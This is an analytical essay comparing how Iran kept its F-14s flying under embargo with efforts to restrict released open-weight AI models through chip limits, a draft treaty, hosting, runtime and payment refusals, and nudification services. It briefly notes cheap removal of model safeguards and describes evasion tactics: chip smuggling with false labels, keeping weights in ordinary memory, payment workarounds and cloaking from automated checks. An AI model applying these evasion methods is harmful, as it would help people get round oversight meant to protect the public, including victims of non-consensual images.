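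In March 2026, during the next war, Israel struck the airport at Isfahan, where Iran kept most of its remaining F-14s. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* reports that satellite images from 9 March showed at least eight wrecks, and concludes that the last of the aircraft are gone. Cooper doubts this, and told NPR that some of the targets Israel had shown were certainly wooden decoys, which had been visible in the same spots for years.

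Cooper also estimated that Iran had about ten working F-14s before that war. About two could be left if all eight wrecks were real aircraft that had been able to fly, but more could have survived if some were decoys or long-grounded aircraft used for spare parts.

Jennings (2026), in *US 'Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, points to indirect evidence that Iran's F-14 fleet may have been destroyed. In April 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to give three retired F-14s to a museum in Alabama and let the museum restore one to flying condition. The United States would presumably be less willing to do this if Iran still needed parts. But one aircraft at a museum is easy to guard, so the bill is weak evidence of how many F-14s Iran has left.

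### Were missing parts the main cause?

Smithsonian magazine attributes the shrinking fleet to intensive flying and a lack of qualified maintenance workers rather than to a lack of spare parts, the usual explanation. But the CIA wrote in 1984 that restrictions on parts had "played a key role" in grounding Iran's aircraft, although it also described poor maintenance and sabotage by ground crews who resented the pilots.

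The timing supports Smithsonian magazine's account, at least for the first few years. If the CIA's estimate is roughly right, more than half the F-14s were out of order in September 1980, before Iraq's full invasion and less than two years after the revolution. Iran should still have had most of its ten-year supply of parts, but it had lost the American technicians and many of its own. Javad said that some Iranian technicians left with the Americans, and the new government jailed others and killed several.

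Still, the CIA reported a severe shortage of parts as early as May 1980. Even a large stockpile can leave shortages, because a ten-year supply is only an estimate and some parts will run out much sooner than expected. The stockpile is also less useful once the people who managed it have left.

Iran's F-14s flew patrols of four to six hours, refuelling two or three times in the air, and every hour wore out parts. Because Iran couldn't order replacements, as an air force with a normal supplier would have, the flying reduced the number of aircraft it could use later. Heavy flying is therefore not really a separate explanation from the parts cutoff.

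The Afghan air force shows what can happen when an air force loses its mechanics while its supplier is still trying to send parts. The United States had built that air force and paid for its upkeep, and contractors did much of the work. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that Afghans did 95 percent of the maintenance on their Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters but 40 percent or less on the other types. Contractors did all the maintenance on the American Black Hawk helicopters.

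The 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban required the contractors to leave with the troops. In January 2021 the American command that advised the air force warned that without the contractors, none of the air force's aircraft would remain effective in combat for more than a few months. According to SIGAR's July 2021 quarterly report, the number of maintenance contractors, excluding those who worked on the Mi-17, fell from 409 in April to 101 in June. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June. For the AC-208, a small attack plane, it fell from 93 percent to 63 percent.

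Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, published a similar account that a former Afghan officer gave to the inspector general. He said that after the contractors left, any aircraft that had battle damage or needed maintenance stayed on the ground, and that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months.

The contractors' departure was one of several causes. The Taliban were advancing, American air support had mostly ended, and every type of aircraft was at least 25 percent overdue for scheduled maintenance. But total flying hours from April to June were almost the same as in the previous three months, so extra flying alone can't easily explain the sharp fall in June. The United States was also setting up a depot in another country to fly parts in from.

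Differences between aircraft types only partly fit the explanation. The Mi-17s, which Afghans could mostly maintain themselves, still met their readiness target that quarter, though 66 contractors were working on them in June, while the Black Hawks missed theirs. But the C-130 transports also met their target, despite having very few qualified Afghan mechanics. There were only three usable C-130s in the country, so their readiness is weak evidence either way.

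The Afghan government fell in August 2021, before anyone could see whether its air force would recover. Iran had decades to recover, and it could train its own mechanics. By 1984 some 120 foreign technicians, including Filipinos and Koreans, were also doing or supervising its most difficult aircraft maintenance. Most likely, a shortage of trained people grounded many of Iran's F-14s in the first year or two and a lack of parts kept the fleet small afterwards, although nobody has measured how much each contributed.

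### A small fleet that kept flying

The embargo changed how Iran fought. Ronald Bergquist, a retired US Air Force colonel who studied the war, found that both Iran and Iraq held their fighters back because neither could count on replacing losses. In 1984 Iran lost several aircraft in renewed raids on Iraq, and its air force commander halted all missions there. The CIA judged that the air force's weakness had helped Iraq regain the initiative.

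However, Iran could do a lot with a few F-14s. According to Smithsonian magazine, one or two of them could make a formation of Iraqi fighters turn back, and Iraqi pilots would then usually avoid the area for several weeks. After Iranian F-14s shot down an Iraqi pilot in February 1986, he told his interrogator that Iran had no working F-14s left.

Most of the aircraft also survived, with 68 of the original 79 left after the war, according to The National Interest. The embargo reduced *readiness*, the number that could fly at any one time, but it did not remove the fleet. Some of the later decline would have happened without the embargo, since the F-14 needs so much maintenance that even the US Navy retired it in 2006. Iran was still flying a few about 20 years later.

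The embargo may have made Iran more dangerous in other ways. Nadimi says the effort to copy American parts helped Iran develop its ballistic missiles and drones, which it can build without buying from Grumman.

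## Limiting the chips that run released models

A government can restrict advanced AI chips at the factory, much as the United States could restrict F-14 parts. How much this affects someone who already has a model's weights depends on how many chips they need to run it, which is determined mainly by how much memory the model requires.

### How much memory a model takes

Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which is roughly the number of weights in the file. A computer stores each parameter in a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so the weights take up

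parameters × bits per parameter / 8 bytes.

At 4 bits each, one trillion parameters take 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the parameters alone need at least seven of them. Seven chips hold 560 GB, which leaves 60 GB for the working memory the model also needs, mainly for the text of the conversation so far.

Real files are usually somewhat larger, because developers store some parts of a model more precisely. Kimi K2.6, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes 610 GB according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, so it needs eight H100s. Unsloth makes compressed versions of open-weight models, and its 2-bit version of K2.6 needs 350 GB. Unsloth's *Run Kimi 2.6 Guide!* reports more than 40 tokens a second with that much memory. A token is a word or part of a word, so 40 tokens is about 30 words.

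### Running Kimi K3.1 Pro

In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,400 GB. Kimi, Moonshot's product website, describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. K3.1 Pro should need about the same hardware as K3, for which more people have published measurements.

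Unsloth's *Kimi K3* gives the full size of K3 as 1,560 GB. Twenty H100s could hold that, but Hyperstack, a cloud company, needed 32 because the software has to divide the model evenly between the chips. At Hyperstack's price for spare capacity, the 32 chips cost $64 an hour. So someone who owns no chips can run the full model for an afternoon for a few hundred dollars, unless the cloud company checks its customers and refuses them.

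K3 is a *mixture of experts*. Its weights include 896 groups, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token, or about 104 billion active parameters. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may use different experts.

Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 208 billion for K3. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second, enough in theory for more than 4,700 tokens. Actual speeds are far lower, mainly because the chips spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory or for results from other chips. Answering many requests at once makes better use of that time. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running the full K3 on 16 H200s, which are H100s with more memory. The system produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 in total for 54 simultaneous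 requests. The user expected newer chips to be substantially faster because they can calculate directly with K3's 4-bit weights.

Compression greatly reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Unsloth's 2-bit version of K3 takes up 861 GB and picks the same next token as the full model about 90 percent of the time. The 1-bit version takes up 594 GB and matches the full model about 79 percent of the time. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* reports that the 1-bit version ran at 36 tokens a second on four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

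It's hard to know how much ability the 1-bit version loses. A different next token isn't necessarily a worse one, but small errors can add up over a long task. Unsloth's comparison with the two closed models is weak evidence because it used a single prompt, which asked for a glass aquarium that cracks and bursts, and because Unsloth made the compressed version.

### A model that fits a home computer

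Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. They take 13.5 GB at 4 bits each by the formula, but Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives the actual figure as about 17 GB. That fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 from 2020, though a long conversation can use up the remaining memory.

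Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of the same model on small desktop computers. The fastest for a single user was a $4,000 Corsair machine, at 19.8 tokens a second.

Older and cheaper hardware can run some newer models faster. Alibaba released Qwen 4 35B-A3B on 3 December 2026. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* measured 127 tokens a second on an RTX 3090 and 34 on a 12 GB RTX 3060, a card from 2021. The model takes up 35 GB, but about a third of that is a lookup table that can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. Bartlett's *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026) found a median price of $300 across 107 sales of used RTX 3060s.

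Bartlett also tested a version of Qwen 3.8 27B that another company had compressed to 7.2 GB. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, but its score on one test fell from 19 to 12 out of 47.

### A draft treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would control chips worldwide. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every large cluster of AI chips in its territory and place it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

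A cluster counts as large if its processing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s or its chip memory exceeds their total of 1,280 GB. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Two copies of the example model with one trillion parameters need 1,000 GB, which leaves 280 GB for working memory. Each copy could run on seven or eight H100s, so both fit under the limit. The same calculation for the real models gives:

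| Model | Memory for the weights | Copies that fit in 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Example, one trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6, full | 610 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6, 2-bit | 350 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3, full | 1,560 GB | 0 |
| Kimi K3, 2-bit | 861 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 1-bit | 594 GB | 2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, 4-bit | about 17 GB | about 75 |

The table counts only the weights, so long conversations would reduce some of these numbers. The full K3 is over the limit only because of the memory rule. An H200 has the same processing capacity as an H100, so the 16 H200s in the user's report are exactly at the processing limit, but their 2,256 GB of memory is over the memory limit. The four B200s that ran the 1-bit version are under both limits, with the processing capacity of about nine H100s and roughly 720 GB of memory.

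The memory rule also appears to have a gap. It covers the memory attached to AI chips, but an owner can keep most of a model's weights in a computer's ordinary memory and accept a lower speed. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test that ran a 748-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB gaming card and a large amount of ordinary memory.

The treaty deliberately lets people keep running existing models, even in the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues want to stop the training of more capable models, so their main limits are on the total number of operations in a training run. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in mid-2025, and require approval for runs above 10²².

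They chose the 16-chip limit to fit those numbers. By their estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret project could therefore do some small training runs, but a training run large enough to be banned would be impractically slow.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for not restricting inference. They think it isn't feasible to stop people using the many large models whose weights are already public, though it is feasible to stop people retraining them on a large scale. They also say controls on inference would need "more invasive measures". Inspectors can look for a large training run because it ties up thousands of chips for weeks. A computer running a banned model may look much like one running a permitted model, so an inspector would have to see what the owner was doing with it.

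Finding the chips is another obstacle. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. To stop the example model, the limit would have to be below seven chips, and stopping Qwen 3.8 would mean controlling single gaming cards.

They accept that their approach would not be enough if a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running already existed, because governments would then have to control inference as well. That is why they want to stop training before anyone makes such a model.

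A limit on cluster size also works better on training than on inference. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so they usually need to be close together and connected by fast links. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything, so someone could run 100 copies in 100 buildings. The draft forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to avoid the limit, but inspectors would have to show that the small computers belonged to one project.

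### What a shortage of chips would restrict

Someone with few chips can still run a released model, but not many copies at once, and not very fast. How much this matters depends on how much computing power each harmful act takes.

Even a slow computer can produce a few pages of harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, in minutes. But chips could run short if the harm needs thousands of AI agents working at once, for example to attack many companies' networks. At the speed in the user's report, running 10,000 agents at 20 tokens a second each would take about 1,360 groups of 16 H200s, or nearly 22,000 chips. Better software and newer chips would reduce the number, but the project would still be large and expensive. With Qwen 4 35B-A3B, however, about 1,600 used RTX 3090s might be enough. A chip limit would therefore push large-scale users towards smaller models before it stopped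 them.

The world's chips could support a very large number of agents. The research group Epoch AI estimates that up to nearly 2 billion might soon exist, assuming that they run on cheap models (reported in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A chip shortage also limits long reasoning. Many recent models do better on hard problems if they write out a long chain of working first, or if the user runs them many times and picks the best answer. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the 16 H200s need about 100 minutes to finish one. A thousand attempts, run 54 at a time, would take about eight days. An owner with 100 times as many chips could finish all thousand in two hours.

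Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that long reasoning weakens laws based on training compute, because a model can gain ability without a bigger training run. Long reasoning somewhat helps a complement control, since it makes the best results depend more on the user's chips. But the model can still do whatever it could do with a short answer.

The draft treaty restricts retraining more directly than any other use. It would ban retraining existing models with more than 10²³ operations. At the researchers' assumed speed, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about 73 days, so an owner could break the rule without a large cluster.

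Removing a model's safeguards can take much less computing power. In the 2023 experiment on Llama 2, it cost less than $200. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, $200 buys 100 hours on one H100, compared with the roughly 2,800 hours that correspond to the treaty's threshold for approval. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a chip limit would have to be very strict to prevent this kind of retraining.

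### Old models and cheaper ability

The hardware that a particular released model needs changes little over time. Kimi K3 will still have 2.8 trillion parameters in 2036. Better software may run it faster, and better compression may shrink it, but compression has already gone from 4 bits per parameter to about 1 and can't go much further.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling much faster, because developers keep making smaller and more efficient models. *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI (Roodman, 2026), tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

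*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from that work. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of about 725-fold. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

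Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that AI prices have fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing. Most of the rest presumably comes from better models and software, along with some price competition between companies.

The 13-fold figure doesn't translate directly into chips, and it may not apply to harmful tasks that differ from the tests. GPT-5.6 Luna is also a closed model, so people can't run an equivalent themselves until a developer publishes one. But even a much slower decline would soon undermine a fixed limit on chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to *train* a model to a given level falls threefold each year. They say governments would have to lower the monitored cluster size at the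 same rate to keep up. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three.

At that point, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and the researchers doubt that governments could monitor them or should try. So they propose restricting research that would make AI more efficient, in addition to restricting chips.

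People who already have old weights benefit only if somebody publishes a newer, more efficient model. In the run-down model, each new release adds to the stock that the control is meant to limit. A government that wants a chip limit to stay effective therefore also has to slow or stop new releases.

### How long the existing chips would last

If governments agreed to stop sales of AI chips, the chips already sold would remain. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that companies had sold AI chips with the capacity of more than 15 million H100s, and the total has since grown. At 32 chips per copy, 15 million H100s are enough for about 470,000 full copies of Kimi K3, though most of the chips belong to large technology companies that use them for other things.

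If chips fail at the 9 percent annual rate in the Meta study, about 39 percent, or 5.8 million, would still work after ten years. If a third failed each year, roughly equivalent to a three-year working life, 260,000 would be left. Those could still run about 8,000 full copies of K3.

A small owner could also keep a model running for years. Someone who starts with 16 H100s and loses 9 percent a year would have, on average, between seven and eight working chips after eight years, enough for one copy of the example model. Chips kept unused as spares should last longer, and the owner can repair servers with parts from broken ones, as Iran did with its F-14s. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by requiring owners to treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and by barring them from selling or reusing parts without permission.

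Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years. Large companies may replace their chips that often, but usually because a newer chip does more work for the same electricity, not because the old one has failed. InsiderLLM's test of a December 2026 model on a graphics card from 2020 shows that old hardware can remain useful.

Gaming cards also far outnumber data-centre chips. People buy tens of millions of them a year, and most of the treaty's provisions would not apply to them. So attrition would eventually limit how many copies of the largest models people could run, but it would take decades to stop people from running the small ones.

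Scher and colleagues rejected the idea that governments could monitor only new chips. Although new production soon outgrows the existing stock, they argued that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, rather than on their share of the total.

### Export controls and smuggling

Existing chip controls are much narrower than the treaty. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Caputo, the purpose was to keep American adversaries from getting the chips they needed for very large training runs. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a three-tier system that limited how many chips most countries could import, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, the type of chip in the user's test of K3.

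Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule meant to prevent this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier in November, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under American pressure.

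Losing this access could slow the release of new Chinese models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas chips entirely. Moonshot publishes its best models, so fewer would be added to the stock of open-weight models. But the rule doesn't affect copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, and Moonshot's customers in China have another way to run it. TechNode reported that Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, had announced support for the model on two of its systems.

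Smuggling weakens the controls further. Stewart reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the treaty's price for H100s, that sum would buy about 96,000 chips, enough to run 3,000 full copies of K3 on Hyperstack's setup. Smugglers probably charged more per chip, and some of the chips may have been newer models. The total size of the trade is very uncertain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

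Chips are convenient to smuggle because they are small and valuable. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and a server that holds eight weighs about 130 kilograms. A CFC-12 cargo of similar value filled a shipping container. Smugglers can use false labels for chips too. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which workers had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

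Because chips last for years, stopping the smuggling would also do little to people who already have them.

### Could a limit reach chips already sold?

Governments could control chips more easily if the chips could report their location or switch themselves off. A *location check* estimates a chip's distance from its response time. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

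In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for checking the location of its chips, starting with its newest generation. The software could help a company notice that someone had stolen its chips or moved them to another country. It is less useful against an owner who doesn't want to be found, because that owner can decline to install it, or can disconnect the chips from the internet and still run models whose weights they have downloaded.

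An on-chip limit could be harder to avoid. One proposed chip would work only for a set period and then need a new licence from the manufacturer or a government. This would make chips much more like ammunition, because owners would keep needing something that others could withhold. An owner who went offline could run a released model only until the current licence expired.

Nobody has yet made these on-chip mechanisms secure enough to rely on against a determined government. A 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues estimated that ideal mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress since that study and thought two to five more years was still the best estimate. Manufacturers would then need time to put the mechanisms into new chips, and older chips would remain in use.

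Scher and colleagues think that fitting some old chips with secure controls could take one to two years, if authorities are already tracking them. New *firmware*, the basic software built into a chip, might be quicker to distribute, but they point out that owners could refuse to install it. The treaty therefore starts with finding the chips and gathering them in places that inspectors can visit.

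Even a perfect switch would be poorly suited to stopping a particular released model. The treaty suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, which makes large-scale training difficult but deliberately allows inference. To block Kimi K3 and allow other models, the chip or an inspector would have to recognise K3's weights, including compressed and retrained versions. Otherwise the government would have to switch off everything else on the chip too, which might include a hospital's software or a university's research.

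## Refusing hosting, downloads and payment for released models

A chip can't easily distinguish one model from another. A company that stores a model's file, rents out the computer that runs it or collects payment for it may know more about what its customer is doing. It can refuse that customer while still serving everyone else.

### From the file to the user

Someone who wants to offer a released model to the public depends on a chain of companies and volunteers:

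| Step | Who could refuse | What they can see | How a user could do without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | Hugging Face and similar sites | The account or internet address, and which file it took | Get a copy from another site or another person |
| Converting the file to a format the runtime can load | People who write conversion scripts or upload converted files | Usually just a download count | Run a saved script |
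| Getting a runtime | Its maintainers, and the site that hosts their code | Usually just a download count | Use a saved copy or another runtime |
| Finding a machine | Cloud companies | The customer's details, the chips, the hours and the payment | Buy a computer |
| Running a public service | Web hosts, domain registrars, app stores and search engines | The public site or app, and often its traffic | Move to another company, or keep the model private |
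| Collecting money | Card networks, payment processors and app stores | The seller's stated business and each payment | Take cryptocurrency, or charge nothing |

A person who runs a model at home needs access to the download site, the converter and the runtime only once, and can then disconnect from the internet. A public service needs a host and a web address every day it operates, and usually a way to get paid. Hosting resembles ammunition more than a chip does, because a company can stop supplying it at any time.

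Models have been removed from download sites before, with little effect on people who wanted them. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but people who already had the file shared it elsewhere. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face, and other users posted copies on the same site.

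A download site can also ask users to identify themselves. Meta made people submit their contact details before they could download its Llama models from Hugging Face. But anyone who had the weights could upload a converted copy that others could download without giving their details.

### How much use goes through a host

There appears to be no reliable figure for how much open-weight use goes through hosting companies and how much runs on people's own computers. Hosts can measure their own traffic, but nobody can count use on disconnected machines. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, reported in late 2025 that open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens it handled. That figure is a year old and covers only OpenRouter's traffic, which includes no local use.

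Download counts don't reliably measure how much a model is used either. A hosting company can download a model once and answer millions of requests with it, while an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts.

Hosts have a large cost advantage with the biggest models. In the test of Kimi K3, 16 H200s produced nearly nine times as much text when handling 54 requests at once as when handling one. Few people can keep that many chips busy by themselves, so most use of models that size probably goes through hosts. A refusal by hosts would therefore affect use of these models far more than use of models that fit on a gaming card.

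### Identity checks on cloud customers

Some hosts run the model themselves and sell access to it, so every prompt and answer passes through their software. Others rent out machines and let customers install whatever they like. These hosts normally see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but don't look at what the program is doing.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing. They would have to find out which of their customers were foreign and verify those customers' identities. For each foreign customer they would collect:

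- name and address
- email address and telephone number
- how the customer pays, and where the money comes from
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account, and when.

Companies would also have to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. The main purpose was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names, a problem President Trump had ordered the department to address in January 2021.

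The proposal would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement came from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order stayed in force, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule under it. American cloud companies still check many customers for other reasons, such as preventing fraud and obeying sanctions and chip export rules.

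Even if the rule had taken effect, the AI part would not have covered people who only run models. Biden's order counted a model as large if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, until the department set its own definition. Kimi K3 uses about 208 billion operations per token, so it would have to generate about 480 trillion tokens to use that many. At the 147 tokens a second in the test above, that would take more than 100,000 years.

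Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. A large training run stands out to a cloud company, as it would to a treaty inspector, but the company can't tell much from the amount of computing about whether inference is harmful. A customer who rents eight chips for an afternoon would get the same bill whether they were summarising contracts or writing malware.

A host that runs the model can read the requests, but it still has to judge which are harmful. A request to find security flaws in a program could come from the program's owner or from an attacker. An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking parts and send them through several accounts or hosts. Some hosts promise business customers that they won't keep prompts, which makes patterns harder to spot later.

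Identity checks are more useful after something has gone wrong, when police want to know who rented a particular machine. They can also deter people who don't want to give their names. But like California's ammunition checks, they can't stop straw purchases.

Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models need so much computing power to run. Those without their own chips depend most on rented machines. But well-resourced groups are also the most able to set up a front company or rent from a country with no checks.

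### Who controls llama.cpp

Much home use of released models depends on one free program, llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA model on an ordinary computer processor instead of an expensive Nvidia card. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it.

Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, examined the 7,681 changes accepted into llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the program affected, and used email addresses and online profiles to identify each contributor's employer. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 types of hardware and 104 families of models.

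Individual volunteers' share of accepted changes fell from about 65 percent in the first few quarters to about 30 percent by 2026, as the core team and company employees took over more of the work. Companies that made models contributed only 6.7 percent of the work on supporting models, and the typical developer contributed nothing to support for its own models.

In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. The company now stores many of the weights and employs the people who maintain llama.cpp. It also helped write the script that converts files for llama.cpp, and its engineers added an option to download models straight from Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues argue that running models at home makes people less dependent on cloud companies but newly dependent on whoever controls these tools.

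They worry that one company could shape what everyone else can do with open models, and they want public money for the software's upkeep. A government that wanted to restrict open models could use the same concentration by pressing Hugging Face to remove a model, drop it from the conversion script and stop llama.cpp from loading it.

This would make the model less convenient for newcomers, but a copy of llama.cpp downloaded last year would still load the same files on the same computer for as long as the computer works. Existing copies of the runtime are therefore a legacy stock too. The code is also under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish it.

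The maintainers have more influence over future models, because a model with a new design needs new code before llama.cpp can run it. If they refused to write that code, somebody else would have to. The work is often modest. The typical model family needed only five accepted changes, compared with 40 for the typical type of hardware. Contributors with no known employer already did 30 percent of the work on models, and the core team did another 34 percent. A determined group could probably add a few banned models to its own version of llama.cpp, but keeping up with every new release and chip would be much harder without the core team.

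The number of changes is only a rough measure of effort, since a change can be anywhere from one line to several thousand. A runtime is also a poor place to stop particular people, because it has no information about who is using it or why.

### Nudification services

The best real-world test of these refusals comes from nudification services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person, usually a woman, into a fake nude or sexual image without the person's consent. Many victims are schoolchildren.

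Operators typically build nudify services on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online abuse and extremism. In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites offering such tools. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and some charged as little as $1 an image.

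Users can also adapt an image model to one person's face with a LoRA, a small add-on file trained on a handful of photos. ISD cites researchers who found nearly 35,000 downloadable LoRAs of real people, most of them on public marketplaces.

### What payment companies did to Civitai

Civitai was the best-known of those marketplaces. It had a large legitimate business, since most of its users wanted add-ons such as drawing styles, but it also allowed sexual images. In May 2025 its card processor dropped it over its explicit content. The same month, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. It told users that payment companies it was negotiating with had required the change, and also cited new laws.

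This is probably the clearest success for payment pressure in the case. Civitai had ordinary customers to keep, and it gave up the part of its business that payment companies objected to. It didn't have to give up all of it, though. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites Civitai as an example of a platform that turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

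In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that people had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned add-ons to Hugging Face. Researchers had counted 35,000, so the ban may have made many of them harder to find, although people could have moved others to places where nobody was counting.

Dedicated nudification sites, which have no respectable business to protect, have found many ways to get around payment companies' refusal to serve them. ISD followed the payment process on 28 of the busier sites. Some showed what looked like a normal card checkout but sent the money through a cryptocurrency company, so the card company might not know what the customer was buying. At least four took Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend in the messaging app Telegram. One site recruited people to accept payments through their own Venmo or Cash App accounts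 and pass the money on, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Each workaround presumably costs the site some customers and some of its income. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

### Web hosts and spare addresses

Most of the sites use the same few suppliers. ISD found that Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 104 of the 181. Another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. Namecheap had registered the web addresses of 65. According to ISD, nothing suggests that these companies know how the sites use their services.

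In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 nudifier sites in 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of them and that Google's sign-on service let people log in to 53.

A decision by Cloudflare to refuse all such sites would therefore disrupt much of the industry at once. The disruption might be brief, because the sites use standard software that operators can quickly set up elsewhere. Many operators already keep spare addresses. ISD found at least 12 groups of addresses that seemed to share an owner among the 28 sites it studied closely, partly by matching the small icons that browsers show beside a page's title. One busy service had registered companies in both England and Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law.

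Operators also hide from automated checks. Patane’s report for the research company Graphika, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes 20 Facebook pages that advertised ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to sites with the same format. Some addresses contained code meant to show a harmless page to an automated checker and the real site to a person.

A deepfake site can shut down for good. MrDeepfakes, the largest known forum for sharing fake sexual videos, closed in May 2025 and said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. But MrDeepfakes had itself started as a replacement, about a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

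### App stores and lawsuits

Apple and Google have repeatedly removed nudification apps, usually after others found them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that both companies took down dozens after press coverage. ISD still found such apps easily in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. ISD didn't measure whether would-be users went instead to websites, which work in any phone's browser.

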